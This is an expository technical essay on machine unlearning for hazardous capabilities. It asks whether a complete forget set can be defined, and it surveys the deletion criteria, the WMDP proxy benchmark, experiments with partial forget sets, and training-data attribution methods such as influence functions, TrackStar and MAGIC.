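# Identifying every training document responsible for a hazardous capability

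## What a forget set is and what would make one complete

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular data from a machine-learning model that has already trained on it. The field grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", and a company whose model has trained on someone's records needs a way to honour a request for deletion. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to dangerous skills, hoping to delete from a language model whatever might help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Both uses start from a list of documents to remove. A person who wants their data deleted can usually point to the records, but a developer who wants to remove a skill has to find the documents the model learned it from. Any proof that the deletion succeeded covers only the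 documents on the list. It is unclear whether a developer could find all the documents behind a skill, or even whether they form a definite set.

### How a model acquires its abilities

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web, books and program code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The training corpus is all the data from these stages, including the model's own attempts.

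Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much data can go into training a model. The company started with 245 billion raw web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. Classifiers sorted these by subject, and further filters removed some of them. The final pretraining mixture held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, but the model processed 23.8 trillion because it trained on much of the text more than once. It then went through a "midtraining" stage on more specialised material, supervised fine-tuning, and a reinforcement-learning run that generated over 100 million attempts. No team could read more than a tiny fraction of this, so the search for a skill's origins has to be automated.

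### Measuring a skill nobody wants to test directly

A hazardous capability is a skill whose misuse could cause serious harm. Testing for one directly would mean writing down dangerous questions and their answers, so researchers mostly use proxies. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the proxy that most of the unlearning literature relies on, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Subject experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid testing the hazard directly, the questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to something dangerous, a component of it, or closely related to it. The preprint has 4,157 questions, and the peer-reviewed version has 3,668.

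Some evidence suggests that the proxy tracks the hazardous knowledge it stands in for. While writing the biology questions, Li and colleagues set aside 122 as too sensitive to publish, and later tested two open models on them. Each model scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after an unlearning procedure. The test covered only two models and one subject.

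The multiple-choice format is a weaker point. Random guessing should score 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The paper dropped every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. That removed nearly a third of the full biology set, which has 1,273 questions according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The four open models in that report scored between 78% and 86% on the full set, well above what choosing the longest answer achieves.

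Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a high score is less conclusive, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) is more cautious about low scores, treating reduced scores as a proxy that does not demonstrate that a capability has gone completely or robustly. The more cautious reading is safer for judging a forget set. A capability is only ever absent according to a particular test, so a claim of absence needs to name the test.

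### The deletion guarantee

Let D be the training corpus and let S be the forget set, the documents named for removal. The remaining documents, D∖S, are the retain set. Write A(D) for the model that a training algorithm A produces from D. The surest way to remove S is to train again from scratch on the retain set, which yields the retrained model, A(D∖S). This is rarely practical for a large model. Beam's pretraining alone used 6,144 processors for nearly four weeks. An unlearning algorithm U instead starts from the trained model and is meant to produce the model that retraining would have produced.

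Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the standard criterion, which they take from Neel and colleagues (2021) and which borrows its form from differential privacy, a theory of how little a computation reveals about any single record. U satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every corpus D, every forget set S within it and every set R of possible models, both of these hold:

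Pr[ A(D∖S) ∈ R ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R ] + δ

Pr[ U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(D∖S) ∈ R ] + δ

The two inequalities compare probabilities because training is random. Starting weights and data order vary from run to run, so retraining and the short cut each produce a distribution of possible models. The inequalities require these distributions to be nearly the same. For any set of models, the short cut must produce a model in that set about as often as retraining does, up to a factor e^ε and a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical.

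These formulas take S as an input, and the criterion holds or fails for that S. No term refers to a capability or measures whether S is a good list, so an algorithm can meet the criterion even if the documents in S have nothing to do with a hazardous capability.

Whether the guarantee removes a dangerous skill depends on how complete S is. Suppose ε is 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105, and δ is negligible. Let R be all the models that pass some test of the skill. If retraining without S produces such a model in 1% of runs, the unlearning algorithm may produce one in at most about 1.1%, which is what a developer would hope for. But if S is missing some documents, retraining without it might still produce a model with the skill in 99% of runs. The same inequality applies to models that fail the test. Retraining produces one in 1% of runs, so the unlearning algorithm may produce one in at most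 about 1.1%, which means the skill must remain in at least about 98.9% of runs.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using one word for two problems. The criterion above describes what they call *untraining*, which means undoing the effect of training on the listed examples and no others. They use *unlearning* to mean removing the whole concept or behaviour that the listed examples represent.

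A dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. Suppose the forget set holds one star and two circles. A model that has perfectly untrained them still classifies the two circles correctly, because the retain set has many other circles to learn from, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. A model that has unlearned "being a circle or a star" gets all circles and stars wrong, whether or not they were in the forget set. Untraining requires no change if the model would have handled the forget set equally well without training on it and those examples had little effect on anything else, because the original model then already approximates one retrained without them.

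The paper defines unlearning using a larger set than S. For a behaviour B, let S-full be the complete set of examples in D that capture B, and let the forget set S be some representative part of it. An algorithm unlearns B if, given only S, it produces a model indistinguishable from A(D∖S-full). When S contains every training instance of B, the two problems coincide. Triantafillou and colleagues add that it may not be possible to specify S-full in practice, which matters a good deal for anyone hoping to compile the list, because only part of S-full does not determine which behaviour is meant. The two circles and a star might stand for "circles or stars" or for "shapes".

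WMDP shows how far practice is from S-full. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the research papers behind the benchmark's questions, and their computer security forget set by searching the code-hosting site GitHub by topic. They chose these texts for their subject matter and did not trace which ones the models had trained on. Triantafillou and colleagues note that forget sets in this line of work may not be in the training corpus at all. An algorithm can still use such texts as samples of what to suppress, but they don't show where the knowledge came from. Experiments have measured how badly deletion goes when a list covers only part of its target.

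The paper's shapes illustration assumes that retraining without any example of the behaviour gives a model that lacks it. That seems fair for circles, but it is much less clear for a skill that a model might assemble from general science. If the assumption fails, an algorithm could satisfy the definition of unlearning perfectly and leave the skill in place. The paper's limitations section also excludes general capabilities, such as edge detection (finding the outlines of objects in an image), because these may arise from many different training examples and need not correspond to a natural subset of the training data. So it matters whether a dangerous skill is more like recognising circles or detecting edges, and we cannot tell which from the definition.

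### Three senses of "complete"

People who ask whether a forget set is complete may have any of three properties in mind, and the properties come apart.

A forget set is *topically complete* if it contains every document about the subject. Keyword searches and classifiers can be used to build such a set, but what counts as complete depends on where someone draws the boundary of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used two filters for the same subject, dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). The stricter filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which took out 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of training. The other used a trained classifier to review those flagged documents and release the ones it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

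A forget set is *causally complete* if it contains every document that contributed to the capability above a stated threshold. One way to define "contributed" is by cross-influence, a measure Triantafillou and colleagues take from Kulynych and colleagues (2025). A document's cross-influence on a question is the difference in how often two groups of models answer it correctly, where one group contains many models trained on the dataset D and the other contains many trained on D without that document. Subject matter is not part of this definition, so the set can include a page on an unrelated topic and exclude one entirely about the hazard.

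A forget set is *sufficient* if a model retrained without it lacks the capability, as measured by a stated test. This is the property a safety case requires.

A constructed example shows how the three differ. Suppose a model is trained on a corpus of ten documents and learns a harmless skill, reading messages in an invented cipher called Vell. The test is a hundred enciphered messages, and the capability counts as absent if the model reads fewer than 25. For simplicity, suppose also that each document adds a fixed number of messages to the score, whatever else is in the corpus.

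| No. | Document | About Vell? | Messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life of the cipher's inventor | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Manual for the cipher | Yes | 30 |
| 3 | Auction notice for the inventor's notebooks | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Schoolbook chapter on letter frequencies | No | 20 |
| 5 | Program that shifts letters by a table | No | 20 |
| 6–9 | Four pages of newspaper word puzzles | No | 7 each |
| 10 | Soup recipe | No | 0 |

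Trained on everything, the model reads 98 messages. Let the threshold for a causal contribution be ten messages.

Documents 1, 2 and 3 make a topically complete forget set. A model retrained without them can still read 68 messages, so the set is not sufficient. It is also not causally complete, because documents 4 and 5 never mention the cipher but each increase the number of messages the model can read by 20.

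Documents 2, 4 and 5 make a causally complete set because no other document meets the threshold. The set is not topically complete, because it omits the biography and the auction notice. The model retrained without the set still reads 28 messages, enough to count as having the skill, because the four puzzle pages that individually fall below the threshold are together enough to produce the capability.

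A model retrained without documents 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 reads 20 messages and fails the test, so those six documents are a sufficient set. But the set omits the letter-shifting program, whose contribution is twice the threshold, and two documents about Vell.

The list of documents 1 to 6 has all three properties, but it would still have them if document 7 replaced document 6, which suggests there may be no unique answer. Whether a list has these properties also depends on thresholds that somebody chose. Lowering the causal threshold to five messages would add the puzzle pages to the causally complete set, which would then be sufficient as well. Raising the pass mark to 30 would make documents 2, 4 and 5 sufficient.

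In real training, documents' contributions do not simply add up. If the corpus held two identical copies of the manual, leaving out either one might change nothing, and both would have a cross-influence of about zero. A list compiled from such scores could omit the most important text in the corpus and still count as causally complete. The same removal can also look sufficient in one test format and doubtful in another. In the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on filtered data fell to chance level when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. Filtering was less effective in the multiple-choice format, where a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of the subject suppressed the answers further.

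### A narrower word and a wider set

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want "machine unlearning" to mean only equivalence to retraining without a precisely specified forget set. Training a model to refuse or scrambling its answers on a topic may be useful, but they would give such methods other names. They say the WMDP benchmark measures the suppression of a capability, because it does not correspond to deleting any well-defined part of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for what Yoon, Jun and No call unlearning, so "deletion" is the safer word for removing listed documents.

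Under the stricter definition, a forget set cannot be incomplete, because it is simply the data specified in the deletion request. Deletion succeeds if the resulting model matches one that never trained on that data. Yoon and colleagues accept two consequences of this definition. Suppose a developer trained a model without permission on another system's worked solutions in mathematics and must now delete them. If the model gained a general mathematical skill from those solutions that it would not gain from retraining without them, it must lose that skill, even on problems that appear nowhere in the deleted data. But if the retain set holds duplicates, paraphrases or independent accounts of the same material, the retrained model may still answer questions about it, and a model after correct deletion should be able to do the same.

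That definition is coherent, and it is probably right for privacy or copyright. For a hazardous capability, though, it doesn't require the forget set to be complete, so completeness depends on whoever writes the list. The list's boundaries also depend on a policy decision. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a request to forget bomb-making covers only step-by-step instructions or the broadly relevant chemistry as well, a question that inspecting the corpus cannot answer.

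*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead enlarges the set. It distinguishes a "real" forget set, which contains texts from the training corpus, from an "ideal" one that adds semantically equivalent variants, including paraphrases and logical entailments, which may never have appeared in the corpus. These variants matter because a model that no longer produces a fact when asked in one wording often still produces it when asked in another. The variants can't all be listed by hand, so the system prompts the target model to generate texts on the subject and stops when new samples no longer add much variety.

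The extra texts could well help a method that works by further training on the forget set. They don't make the set more complete in the causal sense, because a text that was never in D had no effect on the weights. Retraining without the ideal set is therefore the same as retraining without the real one. Xu and colleagues keep retraining without the real set as the most feasible reference. For a whole subject, they define the real set with a function that assigns each text to a domain, which amounts to topical completeness and leaves the difficult part to the function. In the cipher example, such a function would return documents 1, 2 and 3, and no number of paraphrases of the manual would then identify the schoolbook chapter. Their stopping rule has a similar limit, since it detects when the model stops producing new material, which may happen before the subject is fully covered.

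Entailments are also hard to cover, because the formal definition admits a variant only if it matches a single text in the real set, and many conclusions need more than one premise. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system told to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. That statement follows only with a second fact, that the tower is in Paris, which might appear in a travel guide that nobody listed. No single document entails the statement, so even the ideal forget set, read strictly, leaves it out.

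## What happens when part of the forget set is missing

A developer who audits a training corpus by reading a random sample will find only a fraction α of the harmful documents. The rest stay in the retain set, and a model retrained on that set learns from them again. How much of the unwanted behaviour survives as α falls from 100% depends on the behaviour and the removal method.

### Retraining when some of the bad data remains

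*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem using corrupted images rather than dangerous knowledge. The researchers corrupted the images themselves, so they knew every bad example. They trained classifiers on tampered versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled photographs, and did the tampering in one of two ways. To poison an image, they turned a small patch of pixels white in the bottom right corner and changed the label to class zero, so that the model learned to put anything with the patch in that class. To create "interclass confusion", they took two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave half the images in each the other's label. They then gave each removal method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images, in steps of ten percentage points, and measured how well the resulting model classified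 new images of the affected kind.

In the main poisoning test, 1% of the training images were poisoned, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10. Retraining without the identified images worked when the list was complete, but brought no improvement when the list contained less than 80% of the poisoned images. Even 80% was not enough, although that left only 100 poisoned images among nearly 50,000. In the interclass confusion test, where labels were swapped between classes, the effect faded more gradually as the list grew. The tests probably differ because a model can learn to link a white patch to one label from a few examples as well as from many, while swapped labels compete with correct ones, so each removal reduces their influence a little.

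Retraining kept the poisoned behaviour here, so an algorithm that met the deletion guarantee perfectly would have kept it too. Methods that approximate retraining by continuing to train on the remaining images also did badly at removing it.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did much better on the poison. It involves no further training. It estimates how sensitive the model's error is to each weight, then shrinks the weights with the highest ratio of sensitivity on the listed images to sensitivity on the retained images. SSD removed the effect of the poison with only 10% of it identified, but did not reduce the effect of interclass confusion at any percentage. It also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, and its success depended heavily on its settings.

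Goel and colleagues traced the difference to where the model stores each effect. Under poisoning, a few weights had extreme ratios, some around 800, while under interclass confusion none reached 200. A sample of the poisoned data was enough to locate the weights responsible, but interclass confusion had no such small group. A dangerous skill built on general science seems more likely to resemble interclass confusion, though an experiment on image labels can't establish that.

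Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also report success with 10% of the corrupted data identified. Their method, RELOAD, saves the gradient of the model's total error on the whole corpus at the end of training. (The gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the error fastest.) Because the total error is a sum over examples, subtracting the retain set's gradient leaves the gradient for the deleted examples:

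∇L(forget set) = ∇L(whole corpus) − ∇L(retain set)

RELOAD takes one step that raises the error on the deleted examples, resets the weights estimated to be most closely tied to them, and trains the model again on the retain set. The developer can therefore destroy the deleted files before unlearning begins, which is useful for privacy. But someone must still decide which files to leave out of the retain set. If they identify only a tenth of the bad data, the subtraction recovers the gradient for that tenth alone. Any effect on the missed examples has to come from weights they share with the identified ones.

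### Facts left out and facts wrongly included

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested incomplete forget sets on a language model. It used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so the model could only have learned these facts from the experimenters. For each of 20 target authors, five facts were in both the training data and the forget set, five were only in the training data, and five were only in the forget set. The model was also trained on facts about the other 180 authors, which were not in the forget set.

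They then applied gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the listed answers less likely. This table shows the average probability the model assigned to the words of the correct answers, before removal and after 60 steps.

| Facts tested | Before removal | Forget set with omissions | Same set plus never-taught facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught and listed | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
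| Taught but not listed | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After unlearning, the model assigned somewhat lower probability to the omitted facts, but the drop was hardly larger than for facts about unrelated authors. Most of it was general damage to the model, and forgetting did not spread from one fact about an author to another. Adding facts the model had never learned to the forget set barely improved removal of the listed ones, while the probability for the other authors fell from 0.658 to 0.412. At least with this method, padding a forget set as a precaution can damage other knowledge.

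The gradients help to explain both results. Let g_F be the gradient of the error on the forget set and g_E the gradient on some other set of facts, E. A small gradient-ascent step of size η changes the error on E by approximately

η ⟨g_F, g_E⟩

The inner product in brackets is large when the two sets move the weights in similar directions, and close to zero when the directions are unrelated. Kim and colleagues calculated it throughout the removal and subtracted the effect on the other authors. The remainder rose sharply for the listed facts and stayed near zero for the omitted ones. The model had no particular memory of never-taught facts to undo, and their gradient overlapped broadly with the gradient for everything the model was meant to keep.

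This is a hard case for generalisation, because a model cannot infer an invented author's prizes from their birthplace. Documents behind a technical skill probably overlap more, so removing some might weaken what the model learned from the others. Still, the experiment shows that forgetting does not necessarily spread between documents on the same subject.

### Asking the model for the missing list

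If the training data is unavailable, a developer can try to build the forget set from the model's own answers. Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, a system that prompts the model for all the information it has about a named person. Another model splits the answers into single facts, and CONFS sends follow-up prompts about details such as a book's publication year. Finally, it prompts for each fact several times and drops those that the model's answers tend to contradict.

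For the 20 TOFU authors, CONFS produced 300 question-and-answer pairs, compared with 400 in the real training data. It found 37.8% of the real facts, and 43.0% of its own pairs matched a real fact. The scoring was strict because a single generated pair had to cover everything in a real answer. More than half of the missed answers had at least one of their facts somewhere in the list. Even so, asking the model left large gaps. A longer list is not necessarily more complete, since a rival procedure generated 4,000 pairs and recovered only 15.8% of the real facts.

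Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also start from a name in *From Anchors to Supervision*. Their system, MAGE, repeatedly prompts the model about a person, keeps the names and events that recur, and then prompts it about those. This builds a network of associations, which MAGE uses to write the forget set. They tested it on questions about real celebrities with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler variant of gradient ascent. The model's score for recalling facts about the targets fell from 0.68 to 0.33, but its score on neighbouring knowledge, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. With a forget set written with the help of Wikipedia, the score on neighbouring knowledge fell only to 0.65, but the score on the targets fell only to 0.64.

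Neither system identifies training documents. Kim and colleagues call a fact memorised if the model reproduces it consistently, and they accept that this doesn't establish which document the model learned it from. They also limit their method to facts about named entities and leave procedural knowledge for later work. This is a serious gap because hazardous capabilities often consist of knowing how to do something.

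### Missing words and missing documents

Other experiments look more encouraging. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid a random share of the tokens in each document of WMDP's biology forget set. They tested NPO and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to turn its internal representation of the forget texts into random noise while leaving its representation of other text alone. Hiding up to about 30% of the tokens made little difference to either method, but removal became noticeably weaker beyond that.

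RMU lowered the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.9% to 32.3% with intact documents, and to 33.8% with 30% of the tokens hidden. Paraphrasing the documents also made little difference. The questions that models got wrong after unlearning with damaged or rewritten texts overlapped by more than 93% with those the model got wrong after unlearning with the originals.

Hiding words does much less harm than losing documents, because every document is still in the set. You can usually still tell what a page is about when a third of its words are blanked out, and its important terms tend to appear more than once. Wang and colleagues had a language model pick out the words that mattered most for biosecurity, and the masked texts kept 89.4% of them. Unlearning with only those words worked about as well as using the full text. When a whole document is missing, a fact may disappear entirely,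 along with the surrounding text from which it could have been inferred.

RMU may also tolerate missing documents, but for a different reason. It uses examples to find the model's internal representation of a subject, and a representative sample may be enough for that. Wang and colleagues mention work on coresets, small subsets of a forget set that achieve the same unlearning as the whole set.

But a model can score low after RMU and still retain the knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model treated with RMU needed further training on only 13 million tokens of biology text to return to its original performance on the subject, while models trained without the biology articles from the start needed at least 85 million.

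### Training that tolerates missed labels

Shilov and colleagues take a different approach, which prepares for removal while the model is still training. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject so that the developer can delete that part later. In one experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. (Attention heads move information between words, and hidden units process it.)

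A classifier first sorts the training data into three groups, and each gets different treatment:

1. For text confidently labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change in response to errors.
2. For text confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
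3. For uncertain or unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Documents that the classifier missed fall into the unlabelled group, so the whole network could in principle learn from them. But by then the reserved weights have learned to handle similar text, so they contribute much of the prediction and receive most of the correction. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured gradient sizes. The earlier method they build on, *Gradient Routing* (2024), relies on the same effect, and they report that it held up when only half of the harmful examples had been found.

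SGTM was tested on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The aim was to remove the Spanish while leaving a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Data filtering, which drops the labelled stories before training, lost much of its effect when even a few Spanish stories went unlabelled. SGTM's effect declined more slowly, but it left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did. Less information leaked into the rest of the network as models grew, although the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million weights.

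A larger test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove and imperfect labels from a real classifier. At any given level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than filtering did, but it needed about 6% more computation to reach that level. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as for the stricter filter.

In both tests, the missed documents resembled the labelled ones. An unlabelled Spanish story is much like a labelled one, so the reserved weights can absorb it. In the cipher example, the schoolbook chapter on letter frequencies looks nothing like the cipher manual, so the model would probably store what it taught in the general part of the network, where it would survive the deletion. SGTM also has to be in place during training, so it can't help a developer who only discovers the problem afterwards.

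### Why generalising gives up the guarantee

Retraining, and methods that imitate it by training on the remaining data, need a nearly complete list of the responsible documents whenever a model can learn the behaviour from a few missed examples. Gradient ascent needs a nearly complete list when the facts to be removed are independent of each other. SSD, RMU and SGTM can work from a sample because they act on weights or internal representations that missed documents may share with listed ones. How far their effect spreads depends on how much the documents share, and it can also reach harmless knowledge.

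The deletion guarantee doesn't cover this wider effect. Let S be the list and T the harmful documents it misses. Suppose T is enough to teach the skill, so that retraining on D∖S produces a skilled model in 99% of runs, while a method that generalises well produces one in only 5%. With ε at 0.1, the criterion requires

0.99 ≤ 1.105 × 0.05 + δ

so δ must be at least 0.93, and an allowance that large leaves almost nothing guaranteed. The method breaks the criterion precisely because it has suppressed what T taught.

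A developer would prefer to compare the result with a model retrained without both S and T, which is what Triantafillou and colleagues mean by unlearning the whole behaviour. But training that model requires knowing T, and anyone who knew T would have added it to the list. The developer therefore has to rely on tests of the finished model to claim that the skill is gone. Goel and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could guarantee correct behaviour on the affected inputs without reference to a retrained model, and how large and representative a sample it would need.

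## Estimating how much each document contributed to a capability

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution is to retrain the model without it, a method called leave-one-out retraining. Let f be some measurement of the trained model, such as the log probability it gives to the right answer to a question. The document's contribution is the value of f with the document minus its value without. Cross-influence averages this difference over many training runs, because a single web page may well have less effect than the random variation between runs.

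Leave-one-out testing takes too much compute for a large model. For Beam, it would mean repeating the four-week pretraining run several times for each of billions of documents. Training-data attribution methods estimate each document's contribution without all this retraining. Most of those used on language models start from the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in statistics in 1974 and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to neural networks in 2017.

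### The influence function

Write θ for all the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the model's error on document z. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average error over the N documents in the corpus:

R(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now suppose document z counts slightly more than the others, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) for some small ε. Call the new minimum θ_ε. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

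∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

For a tiny ε, θ_ε lies close to θ*. Since ∇R(θ*) is zero, the first term is approximately H(θ_ε − θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The measurement f then changes by its own gradient times this movement. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

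The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The minus sign turns the gradient ∇L(z) into the direction in which extra training on the document would move the weights. The inverse Hessian adjusts that movement for the rest of the corpus. It keeps the movement small in directions where the average error rises steeply, because the loss on other documents soon outweighs the gain, and allows a larger movement where the average error is nearly flat. ∇f then converts the movement into a change in the measurement. If f is the log-probability of a correct answer, a positive influence means that the document made that answer more likely.

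Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to the data points 2, 4, 6 and 12 with an error of ½(θ − z)² on each point z. The best θ is the mean, 6. The second derivative is 1 and the gradient for the last point is 6 − 12 = −6, so that point has an influence of +6 on θ. Removing it corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 1.5, to 4.5. The mean of the other three points is 4. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because it assumes a small change to the data and this one removes a quarter of it. With a thousand points, it would underestimate the change by only 0.1%, because it would divide by 1,000 instead of 999.

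Deep networks break most of the assumptions in this derivation. Developers usually stop training before the weights reach a minimum, so ∇R(θ*) is not zero. The derivation also needs the error to curve upwards in every direction, so that the Hessian has an inverse that describes a minimum, but in a deep network many changes to the weights leave the error almost unchanged and some reduce it. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of H so that H can be inverted. The straight-line approximation is also much more accurate for one document among billions than for a whole forget set, which may be a sizeable share of the data, as with O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter.

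### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, too many for any computer to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. It used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block of the Hessian per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each token is the product of two vectors, one for the layer's input and one for the error signal at its output. EK-FAC treats these vectors as statistically independent, so two small matrices can replace the full block, and then corrects the estimated curvature along each main direction. For a layer with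 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices have about 34 million entries in total, compared with 281 trillion in the full block.

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, not against retraining. This function describes how the finished model would change if training continued with the document weighted differently and a penalty for moving far from the model's current predictions and parameters. An estimate could match it closely and still be wrong about a model retrained from scratch, and a forget set has to be right about the retrained model. The computation required also limited them to models smaller than the assistant whose answers they were studying. The pattern of influence varied greatly with model size, so they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

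EK-FAC makes the inverse manageable, but a full search also needs a gradient for every document in the corpus. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, dealt with this by compressing the gradients. Their method, TrackStar, processes each training passage and each test question in the same way:

1. It computes the gradient of the model's error on the text.
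2. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size, which the training software has already estimated. Otherwise a few weights with very large gradients would dominate the comparison.
3. It multiplies the result by a random matrix that reduces billions of numbers to 65,536. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve inner products.
4. It applies a correction that plays the part of the inverse Hessian. Chang and colleagues compute the correction partly from the test questions, so that it suppresses about 1,000 directions the questions share because they follow the same template.
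5. It rescales the vector to length one.

The score for a passage and a question is the inner product of their vectors. The compressed gradients can be stored and reused for any later question. Chang and colleagues scored all 365 million passages in a corpus of about 160 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion weights. Earlier work on models with billions of weights had searched only a small subset of the corpus, for fewer than a hundred outputs.

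How well a method appears to work depends heavily on the size of the search. TRAK, an earlier projection method, had done well at finding sentences that support a fact among 300 distractors. The usual score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a perfect method scores 1. Chang and colleagues' own version of TRAK scored 0.401 with the small candidate sets and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

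### Influential documents that do not state the fact

TrackStar also provides some of the best evidence that topical and causal completeness differ in practice. Chang and colleagues gave the model prompts asking, for example, which country Carleton College is in. They checked whether each retrieved passage stated or implied the fact. They also trained the finished model on the passage for one extra step and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

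BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found raised the probability of the right answer more. Many of TrackStar's passages stated the fact. Others supported the answer by strengthening the model's general tendencies for that kind of relation, or for common names and entities. A page about other American colleges could make "USA" a more likely answer for Carleton without mentioning Carleton.

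The extra training step measures what a passage adds to a fully trained model, which may differ from what the model would lose if it had never been trained on the passage. The gap between the two kinds of passage also narrowed as models grew and trained on more text. Still, a developer who searched only for documents that state a piece of hazardous knowledge would miss some that helped the model produce it.

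### Checking the estimates against retraining

For a forget set, a good attribution method predicts the effect of retraining without those documents. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing perhaps 1% of it, and retrain the model without each subset. They record the true value of f for every retrained model, then predict the same values by adding up the method's scores for the removed documents. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the true values. It is 1 if the method ranks the retrained models perfectly and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

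Established methods do poorly on this test. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested TRAK and EK-FAC on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on two fine-tuned language models, and both methods scored below 0.4 in every setting.

MAGIC, the method introduced in the paper of the same name, does not use the Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum. Training is a long sequence of updates, and each update depends smoothly on the weight given to each document in the current batch. The chain rule therefore gives the exact derivative of the final measurement with respect to every document's weight. MAGIC computes these derivatives by working backwards from the finished model, adding up the batch's effect on the outcome at each step. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the others. It also fixes the model's initial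 parameters and the order of the data, so the result describes one particular model rather than an average over many possible runs.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on the image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the effect of changing the data weights is only approximately linear.

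Several limitations make it hard to use this method to build a forget set for a hazardous capability. Both language-model tests attributed only fine-tuning data, and the method works only if the training procedure responds smoothly to small changes. Starting the calculation a few hundred steps into training can achieve this, but it leaves out the documents the model saw earlier. A single measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, which for Beam would mean roughly three to five months on the processors that trained it.

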